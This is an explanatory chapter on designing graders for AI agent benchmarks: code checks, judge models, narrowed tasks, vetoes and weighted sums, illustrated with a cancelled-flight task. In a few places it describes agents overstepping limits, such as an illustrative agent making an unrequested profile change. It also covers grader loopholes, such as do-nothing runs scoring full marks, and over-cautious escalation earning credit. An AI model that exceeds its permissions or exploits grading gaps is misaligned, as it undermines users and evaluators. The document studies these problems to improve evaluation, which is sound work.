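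### Why a model shouldn't do the sorting alone

A team with a long policy might ask a model to decide which requirements code can check. Rhodes tested this with four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model sorted 832 conditions into those a fixed procedure could settle and those that needed judgement. On clear-cut examples the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, a regulator of US brokers, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

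The models also erred in different directions on the regulatory conditions. GPT-4o assigned to a judge 74% of the conditions that code could check, while Llama assigned to code 37% of those that needed judgement. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four models leaned towards code, assigning it between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement.

The percentages for the credit agent are less reliable than the direction of the errors. Only 24 of its conditions counted as needing judgement, and the company's own rule set marked 20 of those as needing both code and a judge. The models' main mistake may therefore have been to overlook the part that needed judgement, which splitting the rules beforehand could help prevent. For the regulatory text, another model produced the reference labels. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules, the models still disagreed with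 each other, but this time all four leaned towards the judge. The models are also old, and the study includes no recent frontier model. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later sent 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions to code.

Asking four models and accepting only unanimous answers helped on the regulations. When all four assigned a condition to code, they were right 97% of the time, although they found only a fifth of the conditions that code could check. On the credit agent's rules they were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for assigning every condition to code. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the regulations, but only 58% of the new agreements were correct.

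The assignment rule also has to take into account who fills in the record. The credit agent must not set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can't verify that consent by reading the field, even though the system records it and it has only two values, because the agent fills it in. The deciding fact has to come from a record that the agent can't write at will, such as the airline's transaction table, which the database fills in.

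Rhodes addresses systems that enforce thousands of outside rules while an agent is running, too many for a person to sort. A benchmark usually has a few dozen, so a model can propose which go to code and which to a judge, and a person can review the proposal. It also helps to write each check and try it on a record in which the deciding fact has been changed. If the verdict stays the same, the check is reading the wrong thing. Rhodes uses a similar test but warns that a check can pass it and still cover only part of its rule.

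### Dividing up the cancelled flight

Applied to the flight task, the rule gives code most of the work.

| Requirement | Deciding fact | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| One refund or rebooking | Rows in the transaction table | Code; a judge reads the conversation if there are no rows |
| No other changes | The database before and after | Code |
| Voucher within the rules | Its amount and the insurance record | Code |
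| Consent before the change | What the traveller agreed to, and when | A judge finds the description and the yes; code confirms that both came before the tool call |
| Option suits her needs | The flight's arrival time and her deadline | Code if the task file contains the deadline; otherwise a judge finds it and code compares the times |
| Truthful reply | What the agent's message claims | A judge, with the database rows |

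In a benchmark, code can check the traveller's needs, which were originally left to the judge. The task's author invented the wedding, so the task file can store "Saturday, 12:00" and code can compare it with the new flight's arrival time. A live airline learns of the wedding only from the traveller's messages, so a judge has to find the deadline in them. This is easier than deciding whether the flight suits her, and a person can quickly check the result.

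## Narrowing a task so that code can check it

Storing the traveller's deadline in the task file lets code check a requirement without changing the agent's job. Benchmark designers can also change the job to something easier to check. This makes the task more verifiable, but less expressive if it leaves out the part that needed judgement. WebArena Verified made and documented such changes across a whole benchmark, so it shows both the benefits and the drawbacks.

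### What WebArena Verified changed

In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They repaired faulty evaluations, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with typed and normalised comparisons. They also removed the judge model. ServiceNow, the software company that publishes the benchmark, gives stability and reproducibility as the reasons in its documentation (*Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*). A change in a judge's prompt can no longer shift the scores, and grading the same run twice always gives the same result.

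The new evaluator reads two saved files, the agent's response and a record of the browser's network traffic, so anyone can regrade an old run without starting the websites. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, each result also includes checksums, codes that change if someone alters the evaluator or the tasks. The original paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026) lists 258, so two "Hard" scores may cover different tasks.

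The changes reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues evaluated. If that is a relative reduction, nearly nine in ten of the false fails remain. Part of the reduction may also come from asking easier questions rather than checking answers better. The original evaluator did leave room for improvement, since Gan and colleagues' review of WebArena-Lite found that it had missed about a fifth of the true successes. The two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different agents and task sets.

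### Requiring structured output

WebArena's agents answered in free text. In the verified version, they return a short record in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The record contains the type of work (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), a status such as success or a particular error, the data the agent found, and an explanation of any error. The request also describes the format of the data. For example, one task is to find the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022, and its new wording adds that each entry should have a "month" field and a "count" field.

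The extra fields catch some false passes. The original evaluator checked only the page, so it passed some runs in which the agent was supposed to retrieve a figure but just opened the page containing it. The new evaluator fails these runs. However, it also fails an agent that opens the right page when asked to navigate but reports its work as retrieval. ServiceNow treats this as a misunderstanding of the task, though a user who wanted the page open might not mind.

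A required format can also reduce what the task asks for. One WebArena task asks for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1*, a page on changes to the task data, shows that the new version asks only for each airport's name, state and zip code. An agent with the wrong street or town would now pass. ServiceNow attributes hard-to-grade answers to the old wording and quotes one from an agent on the leaderboard. That answer also listed only one airport, while ServiceNow's structured example lists two.

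### From "main criticisms" to low-rated reviews

ServiceNow rewrites requests that are too open-ended for a format to help. In its example from an online shop, it replaced a request for a product's main criticisms, quoted as sentences from reviews, with "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product."

The correct answer to the new request is certain because the shop's database stores the title and rating of every review, and anyone who runs the same query gets the same list. The agent still has to find the product, go through its reviews, read the ratings and copy the right titles.

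The agent no longer has to understand the reviews, and a short script could complete the new task. The original request required the agent to recognise the same fault in differently worded complaints and to decide which faults were the main ones. Star ratings can be a poor guide to which reviews are useful, since a three-star review may contain the most useful criticism and a one-star review may only complain about a late delivery. ServiceNow accurately describes the change as a shift from subjective summarisation to objective retrieval. Retrieval is a different task rather than a stricter check on the old one, so an agent's score on it is little evidence that the agent can summarise complaints.

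A less drastic change would have kept the original request for sentences and used code to confirm that each one appears word for word in a review of the product. People could also label the sentences that express each common complaint, and the check could require at least one sentence per complaint. The labellers would disagree about some sentences, and every product would need its own labels, but the agent would still have to read the reviews. Another option is to keep a judge for the few requests that need one, as Ishmam and Marino did for two of their 231 goals.

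### A fixed verdict with separately judged reasons

Other designs narrow the decision less and still let code score it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 tasks in which the first impression is often misleading. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent reads the order history. The agent chooses a verdict from a fixed list, and code gives 1 for the best verdict, 0.8 for a listed alternative and 0 for anything else. Code also checks which required pages the agent opened. A judge model given the key facts and the correct verdict then scores the agent's stated reasons from 0 to 1.

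This assumes that each case has a best verdict and that every acceptable alternative is worth exactly 0.8. The table of alternatives agreed with human judgement 94% of the time. However, it gives credit for some cautious choices, such as escalating a case to a person, so an overly cautious agent might score well. The scores also don't measure how the agent explains the decision to the customer.

Opening a page is weak evidence of investigation. On the Wikipedia tasks, agents scored around 30% for investigation, largely because the page that loads automatically at the start can count as one of the required pages.

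The decision score was higher than the reasoning score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task type. On forum moderation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for decisions and 28.0% for reasoning. Sakib and colleagues conclude that agents often reach correct decisions without correct reasoning. The separate scores show this, but the size of the gap means little, because a random choice from a short list of verdicts has a fair chance of earning credit and a random explanation has almost none.

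### Decisions under written rules

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) mainly use code to check the reasons too. Their tasks involve applying written policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transaction rules to particular cases. In one example, two responses correctly reject an insurance claim. One relies on a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss.

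A model extracts the claims in the response's written reasoning without seeing the reference answer. Code then compares them with the reference. The response passes if it applies the required rules, judges every required condition correctly, has evidence for those judgements, combines them as the rules prescribe and reaches the right decision. On average across six models, 40.2% of responses with the right decision failed at least one other check. Experts agreed with the automatic labels on 87.08% of a sample of responses.

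A response can fail even when its reasoning is sound. One unmet condition may be enough to reject a claim, but the reference can require the response to assess the others as well. The 40.2% therefore probably overstates how often the reasoning was unsound. The design also depends on the first model extracting the claims faithfully. It doesn't test finding documents or asking for missing facts, because each task supplies everything in one message.

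This design depends on the reference. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 existing judges and scoring models the same responses without it. Among correct decisions, the best one told complete reasons from incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 57.26%, where guessing gives 50%.

### When to act and when to ask

An agent often has to decide whether it knows enough to act. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, compute the right decision for four kinds of problem, including scheduling a meeting and choosing an apartment for a group. In some tasks, part of the group's preferences is unknown. Let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions if the full preferences are p. A program calculates the actions that are acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be:

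R = ⋂ Γ(p), over every p consistent with what the group has said

If R contains at least one action, the agent should act, and any action in R passes. For instance, if the same apartment is best whether the group cares more about rent or about the commute, the agent doesn't need to ask which matters more. If every p has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the agent should ask about the preference that matters. In other tasks, the preferences are known, but there may be no action that satisfies the task's constraints, such as the budget. The agent should then propose the smallest permitted change to them, together with an action that the change makes possible.

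GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the description of the output matters by giving three models the same 2,160 tasks, both with the original instructions and with an explicit description of the JSON fields. A response is fully correct if both the decision and its content, such as the question or the action, pass the checks.

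| | Right decision, original | Fully correct, original | Right decision, explicit | Fully correct, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.59% | 50.79% | 94.58% | 94.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.74% | 32.18% | 90.56% | 87.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.08% | 50.83% | 95.79% | 95.79% |

Inconsistent instructions caused much of the apparent failure. In the full test, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to change a constraint in all 720 tasks that called for it, but every response failed because the required field for the resulting action was missing or empty. Some responses put the action in another field, and the instructions didn't consistently specify where it belonged. This supports WebArena Verified's practice of describing the format in the request. But describing the format explicitly also improved the decisions, so a benchmark that does this may overstate how well an agent decides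 without the description.

Letting models choose from ready-made answers changes the results again. With four candidates, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 94.72% to 97.59%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 90.56% to 83.43%. Picking a good response and writing one are different abilities, which is a reason for caution about *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025). The paper makes open-ended training tasks checkable by having a model pick the better of two responses.

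The method assumes that someone can list every possible preference and assign a cost to every permitted change, so it misses preferences that nobody thought to model. It also covers only whether the agent needs information, not whether it needs permission. An agent following this rule at the airline might find that only one option suits the traveller and rebook her without asking, which the acceptance contract forbids.

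### Game decisions and the best response

In some games, code can calculate how good each move is. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small language models play five games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. At each decision, the model chose a move and, in a separate call, estimated the probability of each possible hidden state, such as the card its opponent held.

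Kingston and colleagues calculated a near-equilibrium strategy for each game, one that an opponent can barely exploit. They used it to work out what a perfect reasoner would believe about the hidden state, and which moves would be best if the model's stated belief were true. Comparing the model's beliefs and moves with these results separates bad estimates from bad choices. Winnings alone can't do this, because a poor decision sometimes wins.

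The models' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs 39.0% to 52.8% of the time. Random moves would have matched 36.1% to 37.6% of the time, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. Kingston and colleagues withheld 57 of the 180 belief scores because the data couldn't support them, for example when a model gave the same move and the same belief whatever it saw.

The best-response check accepts tied moves, but it assumes later play follows the calculated strategy. Measuring a model's distance from that strategy is stricter because it penalises equally good moves and moves that exploit a weak opponent. The mismatch between moves and beliefs could also come from the prompts, which described the opponent differently in the two calls. The calculation doesn't scale to deeper games, and few workplace decisions have payoffs that a program could compute.

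### The case for narrow tasks and for broad ones

Narrow tasks make results easier to reproduce and compare. *Web$hell* (2026), which proposes a single interface for agents' access to the web, used WebArena Verified's evaluator, so other researchers can apply the same checks. Deterministic grading still requires a working task environment, and *Web$hell* covered only 789 of the 812 tasks because a Wikipedia file that the others needed could not be downloaded.

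Training needs checks that take little compute and stay consistent over a very large number of episodes. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes a system that clones websites and gives code access to their internal state, so that agents can generate practice tasks with rewards that code can verify. The trained agents also improved on websites they hadn't seen, so narrow practice can teach skills that transfer, though these skills may not transfer to tasks that need more judgement.

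*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes automatic checking part of the definition of a valid task. It treats coverage as a separate requirement and measures it by the variety of tool sequences. A benchmark could meet these standards for validity and coverage without containing any request like the one for main criticisms.

The argument for broad tasks is that they represent the work people want done. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, recommends using real problems that an experienced practitioner would recognise and testing the outcome rather than the approach. Bercovich sees no conflict between realism and verification, but the examples come from Terminal-Bench, where the outcome is often a program or file that code can test. For desktop and web work, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that domain experts help define which results are professionally acceptable.

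Experts' time is expensive. *Anchor* (2026) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company, took roughly 3,000 person-hours to build 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. EntWorld generated 1,756 tasks from the structure of business databases, but most only require the agent to look something up. Tasks that take little expert time to build and that code can check tend to become lookups, as the request about criticisms did.

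Which kind is better depends on the decision the score has to support. The list of low-rated reviews is a good test for comparing two versions of a browsing agent. But a shop that wants an agent to tell its buyers what is wrong with a product needs to test it on the original request.

### How far the trade-off can move

Better checks can make a task easier to verify without narrowing it. The voucher check accepts any permitted amount because it tests a condition instead of looking for a stored answer. Li and colleagues' program accepts any action that suits every possible preference. Recording or reading more of the state also helps, as OpenComputer's checks on desktop software showed.

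Consent is a harder case. The airline could add a button that the traveller presses to accept a described option, and store each press in a table that the agent can't edit, so that code could check consent. The benchmark still represents the agent's job if the real service has the same button. If only the benchmark has it, the agent no longer has to recognise a yes in conversation, and the score is a weaker guide to performance in the live service. Similarly, requiring JSON is natural for an agent that passes its results to another program but artificial for one that writes to customers.

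The shop already stores every review, so more data wouldn't settle which criticisms are the main ones. People would have to agree on which ones matter most, and labels from several people help only to the extent that those people agree.

### Measuring what code, judges and nothing decide

A benchmark can make its position on this trade-off visible. Its authors list the requirements of the real job, give each a weight for its importance, and report how much of the total weight code decides, how much a judge decides and how much nothing grades. If wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, the share for code is

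share decided by code = (sum of wᵢ for requirements that code decides) / (sum of all wᵢ)

and the other two shares follow in the same way.

Suppose the shop gives the request for criticisms these weights: 2 for finding the right product's reviews, 2 for copying accurately, 3 for recognising criticism and 3 for choosing the main points.

| Task and grader | Code | Judge | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
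| Original request; a judge grades everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Original request; code checks the source and wording, a judge the rest | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Rewritten request; code compares the titles | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The list has to come from the original job. If it came from the rewritten request, code would decide every item, and the report would not show what the rewriting left out. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the person responsible for the job should set them before seeing any scores. The report should include the weights so that readers can try others.

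If the six requirements of the cancelled flight are weighted equally, the database code alone decides three and leaves the other three ungraded. With a judge added and the deadline stored, code decides four and the judge decides two. Consent counts as the judge's, even though code confirms the order of events, because the verdict depends on the judge finding genuine consent. On a live service, a judge also has to find the deadline, so code and the judge decide three each.

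A requirement counts as checked by code only if breaking it can change the verdict. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 23 τ²-bench tasks on which an agent that does nothing still receives full marks, because the grader doesn't check its messages for any information. If the agent was supposed to explain a refusal, that requirement should be listed as checked by "nothing", however many checks the task has. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build their own tools, applies a similar rule to whole tasks. Its main score includes only tasks with a deterministic check, and it reports the others separately so that an answer can't earn credit for being long or plausible.

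## Combining checks and judges into one verdict

In the flight task, code and a judge model each check some of the six requirements, so the grader needs a rule for combining their results into one verdict. Anthropic lists three options: requiring a pass from every grader, requiring a weighted score to reach a threshold, or a hybrid of the two. Other designs let one grader's result override another's, involve a person, or keep the scores separate.

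In the table, C is the check's result and J is the judge's. Each is 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or a number in between if the grader gives partial credit.

| Rule | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | S = C × J | Mandatory requirements, with graders that seldom reject good work |
| Veto | S = V × Q, where V is 0 after a violation and 1 otherwise, and Q is a quality score | Violations that no amount of quality can make up for |
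| Judge reviews rejections | S = C + (1 − C) × J | A check that often rejects good work, and a judge that seldom accepts bad work |
| Weighted sum | S = λC + (1 − λ)J, with λ between 0 and 1 | Qualities that can fairly compensate for each other |
| Disputes go to a person | S = C if C = J, otherwise the person's verdict | Costly errors and few disagreements |
| Separate scores | C and J side by side | Readers with different priorities |

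If every result is pass or fail, a veto gives the same verdicts as requiring everything to pass. The two differ when Q is a graded score, because the veto then applies only to certain violations and allows partial credit on the rest.

Checks sometimes reject good work. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites an audit of OSWorld in which about one in six runs marked as failed had actually succeeded. If the errors follow a pattern, it is better to repair the check than to review its rejections. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

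### How a weighted sum excuses a forbidden write

Suppose the flight grader gives each of the six requirements a weight of 1/6 and passes any episode that scores at least 0.8. An agent that makes a forbidden write and does everything else properly scores 5/6, or 0.83, and passes. Adding criteria for tone and clarity makes this worse, because each new criterion reduces the weight of the requirement against forbidden writes.

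An episode can fail requirement i and still pass if 1 − wᵢ ≥ t, where wᵢ is the requirement's weight and t is the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.8, a requirement is mandatory only if its weight is above 0.2, so at most four requirements can be mandatory. Making all six mandatory with equal weights requires a pass mark above 5/6, and the weighted sum then gives the same verdict as the simpler rule that all six must pass.

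Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, have a better reason to use a weighted sum. Their 192 tasks run on a simulated Android phone, and many depend on the user's tastes. For instance, a student asks the agent to get some money from his mother, and a judge scores whether the message sounds like him. The score for task i is

Sᵢ = λᵢ × S_rule + (1 − λᵢ) × S_judge

where λᵢ is 1 if code can check the whole task and 0 if only a judge can. For personalised tasks, the weight depends on the share of requirements that involve the user's preferences. The paper's description of this contradicts itself. It sets λᵢ in proportion to that share, which would give code more weight on the more personal tasks, but it also says that those tasks give more weight to the judge. The second statement is presumably the intended one, so 1 − λᵢ should rise with the share. If three of five requirements depend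 on preferences, the judge would get 0.6 and code 0.4.

An agent that failed every coded check on such a task could still score 0.6 if the judge gave it full marks. Chen and colleagues therefore count a task as a success only if its score is above 0.99. With these weights, the agent must pass every coded check and get more than 0.98 from the judge, so the success rate works almost like an all-must-pass rule. They also report average scores for personalised tasks, and those averages still include partial credit from the judge when coded checks fail. On the hard personalised tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.80 but succeeded only 44.2% of the time, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 0.48 and succeeded 2.3% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the judge, since a judge that seldom gives full marks would by itself lower the success rate.

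To test the scoring, four experts rated 26 trajectories. The combined score was closer to the experts' average rating than the score from code alone. This supports adding a judge, but not the particular weights, because the comparison included no other weighting.

### Hard and soft vetoes

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, keep safety out of the sum. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, including office workflows and professional consultations, and scores each attempt as

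score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Coded checks and a judge model determine the completion score. Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later gets to work. There are 125 forbidden actions across 86 of the tasks, and an agent that takes any of them gets 0 for both safety and the whole task. The models' ranking by average score barely changed for values of α between 0.5 and 1.

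Code enforces the veto, and a comparison with a judge suggests this was the right choice. Gemini 3 Flash had the full transcripts, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grader had found. When it also had the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The judge had the evidence but didn't apply the rule, as with Im's forbidden writes. Ye and colleagues describe this as a failure of "trajectory-opaque" grading, although the judge had the trajectory. The count of 27 comes from the grader under test, so it excludes any violations that the code also missed.

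A veto also magnifies the check's mistakes, because a rule that matches one harmless action fails an otherwise good run. Veto rules should therefore be narrow and specify whether a blocked attempt counts. Ye and colleagues match their rules against tool calls as well as server logs, so an attempt may be enough to trigger a veto. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out.

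Some designs soften the veto. *GroundEval* (2026) multiplies the score by (1 − v)², where v is the fraction of tool calls in a run that are violations. If half the calls are violations, the score falls to a quarter of its value. A single violation in 20 calls lowers it by less than 10%, and an agent can reduce that loss to about 5% by padding the run to 40 calls. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies by average adherence to rules on tool use, access to resources and the flow of information, so a clean record on two of them partly offsets a violation of the third. A soft veto is reasonable for frequent, minor breaches, but for an unauthorised refund it has much the same weakness as the weighted sum.

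### What each rule does to the errors

Suppose a check passes 90% of good episodes and 20% of bad ones, while a judge passes 95% of good episodes and 40% of bad ones. (These rates are invented; real ones have to come from episodes that people have labelled.) Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among bad episodes, the judge is as likely to pass those the check passed as those it failed, and the same is true among good episodes.

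| Rule | Good episodes passed | Bad episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 90% | 20% |
| Judge alone | 95% | 40% |
| Both must pass | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% | 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% |
| Either suffices | 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 99.5% | 1 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 52% |
| A person settles disagreements | 99.5% | 8% |

If a judge reviews only the check's rejections, the result is the same as "either suffices", and bad episodes get a second chance to pass along with good ones. The last row assumes that the person is always right. If 90 of every 100 episodes are good, the check and the judge disagree on 17, so the better figures require 17 human reviews per 100 episodes.

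If no person reviews the episodes, the choice of rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of those 100 episodes, requiring both the check and the judge to pass rejects about 13 good ones and accepts about one bad one. Requiring only one of them to pass rejects fewer than one good episode and accepts about five bad ones. The stricter rule is better if a false pass is at least three times as harmful as a false fail. A false pass is probably that harmful when it lets through an unauthorised refund, but probably not when it lets through a clumsy sentence.

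False fails also add up as the number of graders grows. If an episode must pass six independent graders, and each passes 97% of good episodes, only 83% of good episodes pass all six.

### When the errors overlap

The 8% figure assumes that the check and the judge miss bad episodes independently. If the judge passes every bad episode that the check passes, requiring both to pass an episode still lets through 20% of bad episodes, the same as the check alone, and the judge can still reject good episodes.

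Judges' errors overlap a great deal with each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For a panel of nine judges it was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *JuryProbe* (2026) responds to the same problem by sending a panel's riskier "accept" verdicts for verification against evidence.

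A check that reads a database should share fewer errors with a judge than another judge would. But if the correlation on bad episodes were also 0.391, the check and the judge together would pass about 16% of them (0.08 + 0.391 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6)), twice the 8% expected if their errors were independent. An average correlation can also understate a check's value. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such averages miss a signal whose value lies in a small, identifiable set of cases, and forbidden writes are plausibly such a set.

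### Defects that only the judge can see

A more important limit is that bad episodes have different kinds of defects. Suppose the check catches every defect that shows in the database, but a fifth of the bad episodes have only a defect that doesn't show there, such as missing consent. The check again passes 20% of bad episodes. If the judge passes 40% of every kind, requiring both to pass still lets through 8% of bad episodes overall. But all of those have hidden defects, and the grader passes 40% of the episodes of that kind.

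Improving the check cannot lower that 40%. The overall figure also changes with the agent. If a new version stops making database errors but asks for consent no more often than before, nearly all its bad episodes are the hidden kind, and the share that passes rises towards 40%. Missing consent can also produce the worst case of overlapping errors. If it is also the error the judge is worst at detecting, and the judge passes every such episode, the grader passes the full 20%.

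So the useful error rates are those for each kind of defect. To reduce the 40%, the airline needs a better judge, a person who reviews some of the cases that passed, or a record of consent that code can check.

### OptionWorld: code and judges at each stage

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) combines code and judge models without adding up their scores. Each agent acts as a personal assistant in eight simulated 60-day lives, each with 24 problems to discover and deal with. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The grader applies six criteria to each problem.

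| Criterion | What the agent must have done | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Source access | Opened a relevant record | Code |
| Risk hypothesis | Identified the specific problem | Model reviews |
| Grounded discovery | Based this on the required evidence | Model reviews; code checks that the evidence came first |
| Timely discovery | Done so within the response period | Code |
| Intervention | Taken a suitable, permitted action that the environment accepted | Model reviews for suitability; code for timing and the receipt |
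| Success | Solved the problem or kept the user's option open | Code links the feedback to that action |

From the risk hypothesis on, each criterion requires all the earlier ones, so a lucky outcome earns nothing without a grounded discovery behind it.

Two model reviewers read each record separately, without seeing the agent's name or the outcome labels, and cite the actions that support each judgement. The agent gets credit only if both reviews, or an adjudication that cites the records, support it. If a dispute remains unresolved, the agent gets no credit and the result is flagged "uncertain".

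In a run by DeepSeek, the environment accepted a change to a tax record, but both reviewers found that nothing in the evidence supported the status the agent had chosen, so the intervention earned no credit. A grader that looked only for a receipt would have passed it. On another problem, the feedback indicated success, but one reviewer wasn't sure that the action did what was needed, and the result stayed uncertain.

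Across 792 pairs of reviews, the reviewers agreed 99% of the time on whether the agent had recognised the problem and had the evidence for it. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the action was suitable, with a kappa of 0.83. According to the launch records, the reviewers were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two models from the same family can share errors, so these agreement rates may overstate the reviewers' accuracy. The highest-scoring agent, GPT-6 Astra, also belongs to that family, although the masking and the coded checks limit how much reviewer bias could raise its score.

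Zhang and colleagues also report what would happen if every failure with an uncertain flag were counted as a success. Out of 576 results each, Claude Fable would go from 208 successes to 316 and Qwen from 206 to 369. The upper figures are deliberately extreme, but they show that the near-tie between the two depends on how unresolved cases are counted. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* instead tracks how many runs it could grade and excludes runs with an unresolved judgement from its violation rate, unless they also have a confirmed violation. Excluding these runs makes the rate misleading if the runs that are hard to judge are also the worst ones.

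### A veto for the cancelled flight

All six flight requirements are mandatory, so a fail on any of them vetoes the episode, whichever grader finds it:

```
if any requirement is FAIL:             verdict = FAIL
else if any requirement is UNDECIDED:   verdict = a person decides
else:                                   verdict = PASS
```

Before this rule applies, the judge's verdict on the no-change criterion replaces any "undecided" from the code.

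Consider three episodes with the insured traveller who has to reach the wedding:

- **Curt refund.** The agent offers a refund and a $150 voucher in one blunt sentence. She says yes, and it issues both and reports them in four words.
- **Generous rebooking.** The agent apologises warmly, describes the Friday evening flight, gets a clear yes and rebooks her. To make up for the trouble, it also changes her customer profile to gold membership, and tells her so.
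- **Conditional yes.** The agent describes the Friday evening flight. She replies, "Yes, if there's nothing earlier." It rebooks her at once and reports the change correctly.

| Requirement | Curt refund | Generous rebooking | Conditional yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund or rebooking | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other changes | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Voucher within the rules | Pass | Pass | Pass |
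| Consent before the change | Pass | Pass | Undecided |
| Option suits her needs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Truthful reply | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Verdict** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **A person decides** |

A weighted sum with a pass mark of 0.8 would let the generous rebooking through, and a judge reading for helpfulness would probably rate it highest. The curt refund passes because the acceptance contract leaves tone to the agent.

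In the third episode, the contract doesn't specify whether a conditional yes counts. The airline's policy owner might decide that it counts if the agent has checked the condition. Code could then check the log for a search for earlier flights, and the next such episode wouldn't need a person.

### Pass or fail, or partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps the developer see which part to fix. The customer gets no refund in either case, so a company deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the pass rate.

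Partial credit also has to reward progress. A simple count of the flight requirements wouldn't do this, because an agent that does nothing meets some of them. OptionWorld's stages avoid this problem because each one requires the agent to have done something. Grok made timely, grounded discoveries on 50.2% of problems, took a suitable action on 28.0% and succeeded on 23.6%, which is the headline score. The first two figures show that Grok often found a problem but didn't take a suitable action.

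Among runs that pass, a plain verdict hides differences in quality. Dong and colleagues rescored the results of ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official scores separate the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. Scored as pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten fall into one group, although nearly half of all runs beat that human. They propose multiplying a pass-or-fail gate G by a graded score:

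s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Here J is a measured quantity such as speed, J_base is its value for a baseline and J_ref is its value for a good reference solution. If the reference is twice as fast as the baseline, a program four times as fast as the baseline scores 2, and one at least eight times as fast scores 3. A program that gives wrong results scores 0 regardless of its speed.

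A design that rejects answers that fail a check and then scores the quality of the rest needs a quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compute one, and none did in a sample of 20 from τ²-bench. Finer scores also don't always separate models better. On MLE-bench, pass/fail grading separated the top ten models into four groups, while the graded score separated them into three.

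Dong and colleagues report cost separately from quality. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, changing the exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models. A ranking that depends so heavily on an arbitrary exchange rate is less useful than separate quality and cost scores.

### Certainty in one layer

A layered grader's verdict can seem more certain than it is because some of the grader's parts are exact. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) classifies ways of verifying a model's work by the source of the condition being checked and by what a pass guarantees.

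| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the task's text or code | The result matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent fact, such as a known answer | What the agent proposed is correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | Nothing was missed, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing was missed in that domain |
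| L5 | A verifier for every property | Impossible in general |

Moving from L2 to L3 means checking that an answer is complete as well as correct. One of Yin's maths problems had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the system gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was a solution. Solving the equation and comparing the results with the system's answer showed that 0 was missing.

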